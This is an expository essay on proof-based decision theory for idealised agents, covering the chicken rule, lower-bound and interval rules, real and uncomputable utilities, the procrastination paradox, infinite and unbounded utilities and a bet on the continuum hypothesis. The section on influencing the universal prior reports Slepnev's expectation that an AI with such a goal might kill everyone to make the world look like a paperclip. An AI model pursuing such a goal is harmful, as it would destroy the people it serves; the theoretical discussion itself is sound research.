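Spurious proofs do less harm under this rule. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent took the 5 because it had accepted A = 2 ⇒ U = 0 and stopped looking. The corresponding lower bound, A = 2 ⇒ U ≥ 0, is true, and the agent replaces it when it finds A = 2 ⇒ U ≥ 10. A spurious bound could also be too high, such as A = 1 ⇒ U ≥ 1,000. But if that were the highest bound, the agent would take action 1 and receive 5, so S would have proved a falsehood.

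### Nesov's intervals

Nesov objected in the comments that if the best utility is irrational, there is no largest fraction below it. The proven bounds can keep rising forever, so only the time limit ends the search, and the agent may not choose the best action. The post's author replied that there is a fraction between any two different reals. If the best action yields π, some fraction x is below π but above what any other action yields. Once the agent proves that the best action yields at least x, it is certain to take that action, because no other action yields that much.

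Nesov still wanted a better reason to stop than a time limit. The agent could prove that each action's utility lies between two fractions, keep narrowing these intervals, and act once they no longer overlap. If all the utilities differ, it would always choose the best action.

The author first tried intervals but had a counterexample. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem S quickly proves A ≠ 1. It then proves that taking one box gives a utility in [0, 0]. For taking both boxes, it proves the correct interval, [1,000, 1,000]. The intervals don't overlap, so the agent takes both boxes. This makes A ≠ 1 true, so S can be sound.

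Upper bounds cause the trouble because the agent can reject an action on the basis of one that looks false, and then never test the bound. A lower bound can only count in favour of an action, so if it is decisive, the agent takes the action and tests the bound.

Nesov answered that the chicken rule prevents the counterexample, because under that rule a sound S never proves A ≠ 1. Every interval S proves is then correct, provided S can also prove arbitrarily narrow correct intervals. As in Lemma 2, S could otherwise combine a wrong interval with a narrow correct one to prove that the agent does not take the action.

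Nesov also worried that the bounds for an action worth 100 might rise too slowly to ever beat a worse action. He withdrew the objection after the author pointed out that the search lists every provable statement. The author accepted that intervals could work with the chicken rule. Nesov thought the main attraction of lower bounds was that they needed no chicken rule, although they needed a time limit.

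### One number between two payoffs

Another commenter hoped to avoid concrete values by proving statements like "if taking one box leads to some unknown utility, taking both leads to less". This exact form doesn't seem to work, because the comparison needs two values and U has only one, the utility of the action actually taken.

A fraction can link the two cases. Alex Mennen proposed such a rule in a comment under Nisan's post on agents defined by formulas of arithmetic. The agent takes action 1 if there is a number q for which S proves both

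$$A=1\Rightarrow U\ge q\qquad\text{and}\qquad A=2\Rightarrow U\le q.$$

Otherwise it takes action 2. Nisan's agent needed the exact payoff of each action, whereas here one number that separates the payoffs is enough.

The rule uses an upper bound, so it has the same weakness as intervals. Without the chicken rule, it makes the agent take action 1 whatever the payoffs are, as long as S proves some lower bound for action 1, say 0. If S proves A = 1, it also proves A = 2 ⇒ U ≤ 0, because it can refute A = 2. Then q = 0 separates the actions and the agent takes action 1. S can therefore prove that if A = 1 is provable, then A = 1, so by Löb's theorem it proves A = 1. Nisan's definition starts with the chicken rule, so adding Mennen's rule after it avoids the problem.

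### π against 22/7

Let action 1 have utility π and action 2 have utility 22/7. These are 3.14159… and 3.14285…, so action 2 is better by about 0.0013. Suppose the agent computes both utilities one decimal place at a time, even though it could prove U = 22/7 for action 2 immediately.

| Decimal places | Bounds for π | Bounds for 22/7 | Lower-bound rule | Interval rule | Separating number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
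| 1 | 3.1 to 3.2 | 3.1 to 3.2 | equal bounds | overlap | none |
| 2 | 3.14 to 3.15 | 3.14 to 3.15 | equal bounds | overlap | none |
| 3 | 3.141 to 3.142 | 3.142 to 3.143 | action 2 | both contain 3.142 | 3.142, so action 2 |
| 4 | 3.1415 to 3.1416 | 3.1428 to 3.1429 | action 2 | action 2 | 3.142 still works |

The interval rule needs an extra decimal place because the intervals in the third row share an endpoint. (Mennen's rule reaches action 2 by default here. If we swapped the payoffs, the agent would need 3.142 to justify taking action 1.)

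Suppose S proves A ≠ 2 early on. It then also proves A = 2 ⇒ U = 0, so the interval for action 2 shrinks to [0, 0]. Under the interval rule, an agent without the chicken rule would take π, because the number 1 would wrongly separate a payoff of 0 for action 2 from the larger payoff π. Under the lower-bound rule, the agent continues until it finds A = 2 ⇒ U ≥ 3.142, or some higher bound for action 2, and then takes action 2. That would make A ≠ 2 false, so if S is sound and the search is long enough, this agent never finds a proof of A ≠ 2.

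### Exact ties

If both actions have the same outcome, an agent using the interval rule may never act. The agent could also look for a proof that the outcomes are equal, but there may not be one. For example, let action 1 have outcome 1 and action 2 have outcome 1 + r, where r is defined as above from a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in S. If S is consistent, the program never halts, so r = 0 and the actions tie. For any given positive fraction, S can prove that r is smaller, but it cannot prove r = 0, since that would prove its own consistency.

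Mennen suggested taking the intersection of all the sets that provably contain an action's payoff, but did not know whether S would always prove that the payoff lies in the intersection. This example also shows that S does not always prove this. For each n, S proves that action 2's payoff is between 1 and 1 + 2⁻ⁿ. The only number in all these intervals is 1, and S can't prove that the payoff is 1.

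*How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly 2009) shows that no program can pick a best action for all real-valued payoffs, even though either action is best in a tie and the program therefore need not decide whether the payoffs are equal, which is also impossible. Finding the largest of a list of whole numbers, by contrast, is trivial. Suppose a program reads approximations to two payoffs, and every approximation is 0. After reading finitely many, it must name an action, say action 1. If the payoff of action 1 were lower by an amount too small to change those approximations, the program would still name action 1, which would then be the worse action.

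Any program that always outputs an action will output the worse one for some payoffs, even if it is given the payoffs' definitions instead of approximations. For any such program, we can define two actions' payoffs in terms of its output. Both payoffs are 0, except that if the program outputs an action after n steps, that action's payoff is −2⁻ⁿ. The program then outputs the worse action, though the difference between the payoffs is smaller the longer it runs.

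Picking the action with the better of two payoffs is nevertheless strictly easier than testing whether the payoffs are equal, in the classification that *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis* (2017) sets out. According to *Effective Choice and Boundedness Principles in Computable Analysis* (2009), a program can do either task if it may change its answer once. It might output "action 1" at first and switch if action 2 turns out to have the higher payoff, but this doesn't help an agent that has already acted on the first answer.

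Crook and Pauly show that the difficulty arises only when there can be more than one solution. This agrees with Nesov's condition that all the utilities differ. They also show that when every solution gives the same payoff, a program can compute that payoff even if it can't find a solution. So an agent may be able to calculate the best action's payoff to any accuracy without being able to identify that action.

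*Extracting efficient exact real number computation from proofs in constructive type theory* (2022) gives a method for calculating that maximum. For payoffs x and y, the program runs two tests side by side:

$$x>y-2^{-n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad y>x-2^{-n}.$$

To compare real numbers x and y, a program can test whether x > y − 2⁻ⁿ and whether y > x − 2⁻ⁿ. At least one of these inequalities is true, even if x = y, and the program can confirm a true one in finite time. If it confirms the first, x is within 2⁻ⁿ of the maximum, and if it confirms the second, y is. An agent could use the same tests to choose an action whose payoff is less than 2⁻ⁿ below the best available. If the payoffs are π and 22/7, the agent might accept π when n = 9, since 22/7 is larger by less than 1/512, but it must choose 22/7 when n = 10. It would still need the chicken rule, because each test relies on an upper bound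 for one of the payoffs.

When both tests would succeed, the result can depend on which approximations the program uses. Two programs that calculate π differently might then choose different actions. This does little harm when an agent acts alone, but if a predictor runs her own version of the calculation, her prediction could fail to match the agent's choice.

Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, uses randomness to avoid ties. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every program that could be its environment and gives shorter programs more weight. Katayama's variant can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but may wait forever when two values are equal. Katayama therefore makes the last digits of the weights random, so that ties have probability 0. The agent we are considering could similarly add a tiny random amount to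 each payoff. It would then be maximising a slightly different utility, and would still have to wait a long time if two payoffs were very close.

### Stopping too early

The lower-bound rule never waits forever, but its time limit may run out before the agent has proved good bounds. If the agent has proved a bound of 3.141 for π and only 3.14 for 22/7, it takes π and loses about 0.0013. The loss can be much larger in Newcomb's problem, where an agent that has proved A = 2 ⇒ U ≥ 1,000 but nothing useful about action 1 takes both boxes and gives up 999,000. Soundness guarantees that the agent gets at least the best bound it has proved, but that bound may be far below the best payoff.

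The obvious remedy is an oracle that examines all the provable lower bounds at once. The agent takes the action with the highest bound and reports an error if there isn't a highest one. This already fails when the best payoff is π, because there are infinitely many fractions below π and no largest among them. A discussion in 2013 produced a worse problem, which affects whole-number payoffs too:

1. Suppose S proves that the agent reports an error.
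2. S then proves that the agent takes no action, so it proves every lower bound for every action.
3. There is no highest bound, so the agent reports an error.

S can prove that step 1 leads to step 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent reports an error. If S is sound, the agent does report an error. The agent therefore needs something like the chicken rule if it drops the time limit.

### When there is no best action

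With finitely many actions, some action is always at least as good as the rest. Mennen suggested comparing the actions in pairs and choosing one that no other beats. With infinitely many actions, there may be no such action. Suppose the agent can name any positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n. It receives 0.9 for naming 10 and 0.99 for naming 100, and it could always receive more by naming a larger number.

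The interval rule never stops here, because there are always more actions to compare. Under the lower-bound rule, the agent takes the best action it has found when time runs out, though a longer search would have found a better one. It could instead decide in advance how much loss to accept. For example, naming 1,000 brings it within 0.001 of any higher payoff it could receive. If the payoff is n itself, the agent cannot limit its loss this way, and the problem becomes what Mennen called a "name the biggest number" contest.

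*Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality* follows up on a post that used a number-naming game to argue that perfect rationality does not exist. The follow-up assumes that the game takes place outside ordinary time, so the agent loses nothing by taking longer. If naming a longer number took time, and the agent valued that time, there could be a best number to name.

### Nisan's question

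Nisan's post appeared five days after the lower-bound rule and ended with a list of questions, including how to handle payoffs that are real numbers. Nisan's agent reasons in PA, whose variables stand for whole numbers. Three whole numbers are enough to encode any fraction, so a formula can express "there is a fraction q such that …", but whole numbers can't encode all the reals. Some of Nisan's proofs also require that PA can prove any two different fractions are different, which it can't always do for numbers with arbitrary definitions.

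Mennen's rule avoids both difficulties because q can be a fraction and the agent never has to name either payoff exactly. Suppose programs approximate the payoffs, and PA proves upper and lower bounds for each that are as close together as we like. If action 1 has the higher payoff, some fraction lies between the two payoffs, and PA proves that this fraction is below action 1's payoff and above action 2's. If action 2 has the higher payoff, the chicken rule ensures that PA doesn't prove this for any fraction, so the agent takes action 2. If the payoffs are equal, either action is acceptable. Mennen's comment thus answers Nisan's question for two actions and payoffs of this kind. It doesn't provide a program, and Pauly's result rules out one that works for all real payoffs.

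Later work in provability logic mostly uses a short list of possible outcomes. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, for example, starts with only two, so the agent never has to compare two real numbers.

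## Infinite and uncomputable outcomes

An outcome can be hard to evaluate even when it has only two possible values. Suppose a machine stands beside a button in a world that never ends. A history of this world is an endless string of digits, with a 1 for each day the machine presses the button and a 0 for every other day. Let the utility U be 1 if the string contains a 1, and 0 if it doesn't.

No program can compute U from the history. Suppose one could, and we gave it the history in which the machine never presses the button. The program would output 0 after reading finitely many days, say the first thousand. We could then give it a history in which the machine presses the button only on day 1,001. The program would read the same first thousand days and again output 0, but U is 1 for this history.

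### Computable utilities are continuous

The same argument limits every computable utility. To calculate a utility to within some margin of error, a program reads only the beginning of the history, so it gives the same answer for every history that begins that way. Histories that agree for long enough must therefore have nearly equal utilities, a property called continuity. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) defines a utility as computable if programs can compute a lower and an upper bound from any initial stretch of the history, and both bounds approach U as the stretch grows. In the button example, the best bounds stay at 0 and 1 as long as the machine leaves the button alone.

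If a first press on day n is instead worth 2⁻ⁿ, the utility is continuous. After ten days without a press, the utility lies between 0 and 2⁻¹¹, whatever happens later.

Continuity also affects whether an optimal policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend the theoretical agent AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility over histories, and show that this guarantees an optimal policy. They also give a discontinuous utility that has none. First pressing a button on day t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth 0. Waiting another day before pressing is always better, but an agent that always waits gets 0. The utility is discontinuous because "press on day t" agrees with "never press" for longer as t grows, yet its value approaches 1 rather than 0. Some discontinuous utilities do have an optimal policy. For example,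 if pressing on any day is worth 1 and never pressing is worth 0, pressing on the first day is optimal.

### What a proof can settle

An agent that has a definition of the history can do more than a program that only reads it. Suppose the machine has a counter that shows 0 on day 0 and goes up by A each day, where A is the agent's action, 1 or 2. The machine presses the button when the counter shows 1,001. If A = 1, that happens on day 1,001. If A = 2, the counter starts at an even number and stays even, so by induction it never shows 1,001. PA therefore proves

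$$A=1\Rightarrow U=1,\qquad A=2\Rightarrow U=0.$$

Someone could watch the machine for a million years after action 2 and still not know from watching that U is 0.

The proof needs induction because a proof has finitely many lines, so it can't establish "never" by checking the days one at a time. Another machine might press the button on day n if n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. PA is consistent, so this machine never presses the button. For each particular day, PA can prove by checking that the machine does not press the button on that day. But PA can't prove that the machine never presses it, since that would prove PA's own consistency.

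Since PA does not prove that the machine never presses the button, it has a nonstandard model in which the machine presses it on one of the extra days that come after all the ordinary ones. U is 1 in this model, although the machine does not press the button on any day that anyone could check.

If a machine follows a program, PA can prove any press on an ordinary day by tracing the machine's work up to that day. For such a machine, "never" is therefore the only answer that can be true but unprovable in PA.

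### The procrastination paradox

A variant replaces the machine with an endless line of agents, one for each day. They all want somebody to press the button eventually, but each would rather leave it to a later agent. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will press it.

Suppose the agents trust whatever their theory proves. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that someone later will. Since today's agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button after today, so it does not press the button itself. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox. If there were a last day, the agent on that day would have nobody to rely on and would press the button.

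*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes two ways this kind of trust fails. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, because by Löb's theorem a theory that proves its own soundness proves everything. Agents that trust their future selves without such a reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and they put tasks off forever. Each day, such an agent believes that a later self will press the button. This belief is false, but it holds in a nonstandard model, so the agent never derives a contradiction from it.

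Agents that reason in PA alone, with a halting oracle to tell them what PA proves, do not procrastinate. To prove that some later agent presses the button, PA would have to prove that the later agent finds no such proof. PA would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. The first agent therefore presses the button, but it would do so even if it had a reliable successor, because it cannot prove that the successor would press.

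### Utilities on events instead of worlds

Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2020) uses the button in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* to argue against a common view of rational preference. In this view, a possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function gives each world a number that a program can compute from that world. Someone might well want the button pressed eventually and not mind when, but this view excludes that preference because it is discontinuous.

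Demski proposes starting from events, as in the framework of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. "The machine presses the button tomorrow" is an event, and "and", "or" and "not" combine events into others. Each event E has a probability P(E) and a value V(E). If E and F can't both happen, the values must satisfy

$$V(E\text{ or }F)=\frac{P(E)V(E)+P(F)V(F)}{P(E)+P(F)}.$$

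The framework does not need complete worlds. However detailed an event is, it may always be possible to add more detail.

Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to the button never being pressed and probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ to a first press on day n, starting from day 1. After n days without a press, the probability that one will still come is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). If a press is worth 1, the value of the agent's situation falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9 over the first three days without a press. These values are easy to calculate, although no program can compute U from a complete history. Pressing the button today has value 1, so the agent presses it.

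*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* does not present this as a solution to the procrastination paradox. If delay brings some benefit, an agent could keep expecting to press the button later and never press it. Demski compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers, which is also consistent.

Probabilities can have the same fault. An agent can be certain that a press will come while giving probability 0 to a press on each particular day. The usual theory rules this out by requiring the probability of a press on some day to equal the sum of the probabilities of a first press on each day. Demski says in a comment that the event-based framework doesn't have this requirement, because no agent can enforce it by checking finitely many events.

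One commenter objected that the difficulty came from a bad choice of worlds, since the utility is trivial to compute if the only worlds are "pressed" and "never pressed". Demski answered that an agent observes what happens each day, not whether the button is ever pressed, and added small daily rewards that never outweigh the button, so that a world has to specify what happens each day.

### Kosoy's response

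In a comment on Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy called discontinuous utilities strange and poorly motivated, and pointed out that an optimal policy may not exist under them. Demski replied that an agent could aim to limit its losses instead, and that a theory that excludes such utilities might exclude some human preferences.

In a later review, Kosoy agreed that preferences should not have to refer to fundamental physics, but doubted that events make uncomputable utilities manageable. The calculation above is easy because its probabilities are simple. Suppose instead that someone generates a random program before the first day, and the machine presses the button on day n if that program halts after n steps. The probability of any given sequence of presses over the first thousand days is computable. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, the probability that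 a random program halts. The agent's expected utility is therefore uncomputable, even though the agent never evaluates a complete world.

Kosoy's example is a strong objection to the claim that working with events makes the relevant expectations computable. It is less of a problem for an agent that only needs to rank its actions. If action 1 makes the machine press the button tomorrow, the agent can prove A = 1 ⇒ U = 1. No action can do better, so the agent can take action 1 without knowing the probability of a press under action 2.

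### Influencing the universal prior

An uncomputable probability can also be the very thing an agent cares about. In December 2011 Slepnev proposed, in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, that an agent could care about the universal prior. This gives each finite string x of binary digits the probability that a randomly composed program prints it:

$$P(x)=\sum_{p\text{ prints }x}2^{-|p|},$$

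where |p| is the length of the program p in bits.

Slepnev wanted to make a UDT agent care about the real world. Dai's agent has preferences over the runs of programs, but we don't know which program describes our physics, and it seems hard to detect paperclips in the run of an arbitrary program. We could instead choose a string x that describes the shape of a paperclip and let U be P(x). Some of the programs in the sum simulate our world, including the agent, and print what is at a certain place in it. Suppose one of these programs is 500 bits long and the agent controls what is at that place. The agent's action then determines whether the program adds 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to the probability of x or to that of another string, so the agent has to change the real world to raise P(x).

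Slepnev expected a powerful AI with this goal to make our world look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible, even if that meant killing everyone. He also warned against using strings that describe happy brains, because many other human values would still be lost.

A commenter doubted that short programs could find the string. Locating and interpreting computer memory in a simulated universe might take more data than specifying the universe and the contents of the memory. If so, programs that print x directly would account for almost all of P(x). But the agent can't affect those programs, so its choice would still depend on the remainder.

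The utility need not be an average over worlds either. In Slepnev's example, an agent that wants a balance between paperclips and staples minimises

$$|P(\text{clip})-P(\text{staple})|.$$

Suppose programs outside the agent's influence give the paperclip string 0.003 and the staple string 0.001, and the agent can add 0.001 to either. Making a paperclip leaves a difference of 0.003 between the two totals, and making a staple leaves 0.001, so the agent makes a staple. If the first two numbers were swapped, it would make a paperclip. An agent that gave each object a fixed value and averaged over programs would make the same object in both cases.

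### Control over the arithmetical hierarchy

The same month, a LessWrong user replied by applying the idea to Chaitin's constant, Ω. Some of the programs that contribute to Ω contain the agent, so the agent can influence Ω too. The digits of Ω determine which programs halt, so a program that could read them would have a halting oracle. Programs with this oracle have their own halting probability, whose digits provide a stronger oracle, and so on. The user asked whether the agent therefore influences the whole arithmetical hierarchy.

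The arithmetical hierarchy classifies statements about whole numbers by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". "There is a day with a press" belongs to the first level, and "For every day, there is a later day with a press" belongs to the second. A halting oracle can't decide every second-level statement.

The commenters concluded that this influence was not unusual. An agent can influence a statement at any level if it can work out how the statement depends on its action. Suppose the machine presses the button every day if A = 1 and only once if A = 2. The agent can easily prove, without an oracle, that the second-level statement is true if A = 1 and false if A = 2. A statement's level limits general methods for deciding statements of that form, but a particular statement may still have a short proof.

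### How much of Chaitin's constant a theory can prove

Any sound theory S whose axioms a program can list proves only finitely many binary digits, or bits, of Ω. For the first n bits, the argument runs as follows:

1. Given the first n bits of Ω, a program can find out which programs of up to n bits halt. It runs all programs side by side and adds 2⁻ˡ to a total whenever a program of length l halts. It stops when the total reaches the number that the n bits describe. No program of up to n bits that is still running will ever halt, because that would push the total above Ω.
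2. It can then collect everything these halting programs print and write down a string that none of them prints.
3. Suppose S proved the first million bits. A program could search the proofs of S for those bits and then write down a string that no program of up to a million bits prints.
4. The searching program itself needs only the axioms of S, the number one million and some instructions. If these take fewer than a million bits, we have a contradiction.

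So S proves fewer than a million of the initial bits of Ω, unless its axioms are enormously long. Gregory Chaitin proved a similar limit for bits in any position. An agent betting on a sufficiently distant bit would therefore find no proof in S of which bet wins.

The agent may still be able to increase Ω. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits halts if agent() returns 1 and runs forever if it returns 2. The agent runs some other programs, which do not depend on it, until those that have halted contribute a total of q. It can then prove

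$$A=1\Rightarrow \Omega\ge q+2^{-10{,}000},\qquad A=2\Rightarrow \Omega\ge q.$$

If the agent prefers a larger Ω and compares lower bounds, it takes action 1. This choice could still be wrong, because a program that the agent has not run for long enough might halt only if the agent returns 2. An agent that waited until the intervals no longer overlapped would have to know Ω to about 10,000 bits, and it would wait forever if S doesn't prove that many.

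The universal prior is similar, since running programs gives better and better lower bounds on P(x). Balancing paperclips and staples is harder, because the agent also needs upper bounds to guarantee that the difference is small, and these require proofs that certain programs will never print the string.

### Ordering infinite outcomes

With infinite outcomes, the agent may know exactly what each action leads to and still not know which result is better. In the endless row of lamps, it preferred all lamps lit to only the even ones, because the first set contains the second. This rule can't compare the even lamps with the odd ones. Counting the lit lamps gives an answer for every pair, but it ranks "all" and "even" as equal, since both sets are infinite.

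An ordering has to compare the outcomes that appear in the agent's moral arguments, and it must not contain cycles. It also has to treat two descriptions of the same set alike, even if S can't prove that they describe the same set. If the outcomes are uncertain, the agent must also be able to compare gambles, such as a 50% chance of lighting every lamp and a certainty of lighting the even-numbered ones.

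*Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Inter-generational Equity* shows that no numerical measure of welfare across infinitely many generations satisfies two modest conditions, Pareto and equity between generations. If each lamp represents a generation that is well off when the lamp is lit, the Pareto condition requires that lighting another lamp always makes the outcome better. Equity requires that swapping the states of two lamps leaves the outcome equally good.

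For the lamps, the impossibility has a short proof:

1. Label the lamps with the fractions between 0 and 1, using each fraction once. For every real number r between 0 and 1, let L(r) be the outcome in which exactly the lamps with labels below r are lit. Let L⁺(r) be the same outcome with one more lamp lit. By the Pareto condition, L⁺(r) has a higher number than L(r), so there is a gap between the two numbers.
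2. If s is larger than r, L(s) has infinitely many lit lamps that L(r) does not. By equity, the extra lamp in L⁺(r) might as well be one of these. L(s) then has all the lit lamps of L⁺(r) and more, so its number is higher. The gaps for r and s therefore do not overlap.
3. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions for that.

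An agent that accepts both conditions can still rank many outcomes without numbers. For example, it can rank one outcome above another if the first has all the lamps lit that the second has and more, perhaps after finitely many swaps. But no real-valued U can represent all its preferences, so the agent can't always replace the outcome O with a utility U, as Nesov does.

### Unbounded utilities

Even finite outcomes cause trouble if there is no limit on how good they can be. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values two dollars exactly twice as much as one, and so on for any amount. In the St. Petersburg gamble, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if this happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. If the gamble ended after n flips, it would be worth

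$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 4+\dots+\tfrac1{2^n}\cdot 2^n=n$$

dollars. The full gamble is therefore worth more to Lin than any finite amount. But it always pays a finite amount, so it is worth less than anything that is better than every finite amount. No outcome could be worth exactly as much as the gamble. Adding infinite numbers to the scale of utilities doesn't help, because the gamble would fall below all of them.

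Suppose Lin has a ticket for one such gamble, and somebody across town offers her a ticket for another, plus $100, in exchange for hers. The trip costs $50, which seems worth it. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket paid $16. Her own is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and has wasted $50. She would have refused the trade after any result, so she could have known before she left that she would refuse.

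Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to a principle they call Countable Independence. Suppose we split two gambles into matching parts, possibly infinitely many, with the same probabilities. If each part of the first gamble is at least as good as the matching part of the second, then the first gamble is at least as good as the second, and if some part is also better, the first gamble is better. The St. Petersburg gamble X violates this principle. We can split X into its possible payoffs, or into copies of X with the same probabilities. Each copy of X is better than the matching payoff, so X would have to be better than itself.

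Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also show, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, that an agent with unbounded utilities may have to prefer one gamble to another with exactly the same chances of every payoff. For example, let Y pay twice what X pays if a separate coin lands heads and $2 if it lands tails, and let Z do the reverse. X, Y and Z have the same chances of each payoff. But Y and Z together always pay $2 more than twice what X pays, so Lin can't value all three equally.

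If utilities have no lower limit either, even the sign of a gamble's value can be unclear. Suppose payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, 2.53125 and so on. If we group these products in pairs from the start, every pair has a negative sum, but if we leave the first on its own and pair the rest, every group has a positive sum. Someone who holds that a gamble is bad if all its parts are bad, and good if all its parts are good, must therefore call this gamble both good and bad.

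An agent may face gambles like these even if nobody offers them. De Blanc considers an agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower bound that a program can calculate from the environment's code. If programs can also find observations that guarantee as much utility as we like, then the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined.

The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. For each n, de Blanc constructs an environment that uses the program with the largest output to provide a utility of at least B(n). The lower bounds on the probabilities of these environments shrink only at a computable rate, so the utility times the probability is at least 1 for infinitely many n.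 The expected utility sum therefore has no finite value.

de Blanc suggests that a bounded utility may be the simplest way out. The agent could also consider fewer environments, or have an uncomputable utility. For example, let U be the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's observations. This utility is unbounded and uncomputable, but its expected value is finite.

A bounded utility has its own problem. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Suppose we start with a certain gain and repeatedly make it much larger while multiplying its probability by 0.999. After 10,000 steps, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, and it keeps shrinking towards zero with more steps. Someone who accepts every step and has transitive preferences is reckless, because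 they give up the certain gain for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Someone who refuses a step is timid, because they pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. Anyone with a bounded utility must refuse a step once the utility of the gain is close enough to the bound.

Countable Independence rules out an endless series of outcomes, each at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline. Russell and Isaacs show that it still allows some infinite value. Suppose a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. A person can follow the principle by choosing whichever option has the higher chance of the aquarium, and considering the chance of the park only when there is a tie.

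These results matter only when the agent must weigh outcomes by their probabilities. If it has proved an exact finite utility for each of two actions, it can compare the two numbers, even if its utility function is unbounded.

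## Acting when the axioms do not settle the outcome

An agent often has to act before it has proved what its actions lead to, either because the proof is too long to find in time or because no proof exists.

Suppose an action succeeds if the 87,653rd digit of π is even. A program can calculate that digit, so PA proves either that it is even or that it is odd. An agent can find out which by thinking for longer, whereas no amount of thinking would reveal how an unseen coin landed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses this digit to explain logical uncertainty.

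S can always prove what a halting program returns, but it may not be able to settle an axiomatic outcome. For example, suppose the machine presses the button only on a day whose number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Then PA can't prove that the button is never pressed.

### A bet on the continuum hypothesis

Write CH for the continuum hypothesis. Action 1 pays 1,000 if CH is true and 0 if it is false, and action 2 pays 500 either way. The agent reasons in ZFC, and the axioms for its utility are

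$$\begin{aligned}
&\alpha(1)\text{ and CH}\Rightarrow U=1{,}000\\
&\alpha(1)\text{ and not CH}\Rightarrow U=0\\
&\alpha(2)\Rightarrow U=500.
\end{aligned}$$

For each action, ZFC proves that exactly one number satisfies these axioms. For action 1, however, that number is 1,000 in some models of ZFC and 0 in others.

The halting-oracle agent needs a provable value for every action, so it gets no answer here. It finds a provable value of 500 for action 2. Suppose it also found a proof of A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000.

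1. ZFC would then prove that A = 1 implies CH.
2. A = 1 is a statement of arithmetic, because it describes what the agent program returns. Cohen's method can turn a model of ZFC into one where CH is false without changing the truth of any statement of arithmetic.
3. If A = 1 were true in some model, Cohen's method would give a model where A = 1 is true and CH is false, which contradicts step 1. So A = 1 would be false in every model, and ZFC would prove A ≠ 1.
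4. The chicken rule would then make the agent take action 1, so ZFC would have proved a falsehood.

Therefore, if ZFC is sound, no such proof exists. A similar argument, using Gödel's construction of models where CH is true, rules out a proof of A = 1 ⇒ U = 0. The agent gives up, although it could have had 500 for certain. The second step also shows that calculation can't help, because ZFC would not settle CH even if someone told the agent what every program does.

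The lower-bound rule does better. ZFC proves A = 1 ⇒ U ≥ 0 and A = 2 ⇒ U ≥ 500, and it proves no higher bound for action 1, so the agent takes action 2. Searching from the best outcome down also leads to action 2, since no action provably leads to 1,000 and action 2 provably leads to 500.

But the lower-bound rule is extremely cautious. An agent following it would still choose action 2 even if action 2 paid only 1 and action 1 paid a billion when CH is true. In effect, the rule ranks each action by its payoff in the worst model for that action, even if hardly anyone takes that model seriously. If action 1 paid 1,000 on condition that ZFC is consistent, the agent would again choose action 2 for 500, because "ZFC is inconsistent" is true in some nonstandard models.

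An agent that assigns probability p to CH can weigh the models instead. Action 1 has an expected utility of 1,000p, so the agent takes it when p is greater than one half. If action 2 had a utility of only 1, any p above 0.001 would be enough.

### What the credence could mean

Set theorists and philosophers disagree about whether CH has a truth value. On what *Formalism 25* (2025) calls the universe view, there is a single universe of sets in which every question about sets has a definite answer, so p is an ordinary credence about an unknown fact. The set theorist Hugh Woodin has defended this attitude against those who call statements that vary between models "inherently vague". In a passage that *A transcendental view on the continuum* (2015) quotes, he argues that the independence results show only that CH is a difficult problem. He also proposed a new axiom that would make CH false, according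 to *Mathematical conceptualism*. An agent who held the universe view and found this axiom convincing would lower p and take the 500.

Hamkins defends a multiverse view, on which there are many universes of sets. CH is true in some and false in others, and Hamkins thinks that what mathematicians already know about this settles the question. On this view, there is no unknown fact for p to measure. The agent knows that action 1 yields 1,000 in some universes and 0 in others, so p can only be the weight the agent gives to the universes where it yields 1,000, and no discovery could show that weight to be wrong. *Higher-Order Platonism and Multiversism* (2023) gives a matching account of truth, on which every statement about sets is definitely true or false in a given structure. The bet is therefore incomplete, on this account, until somebody names the structure.

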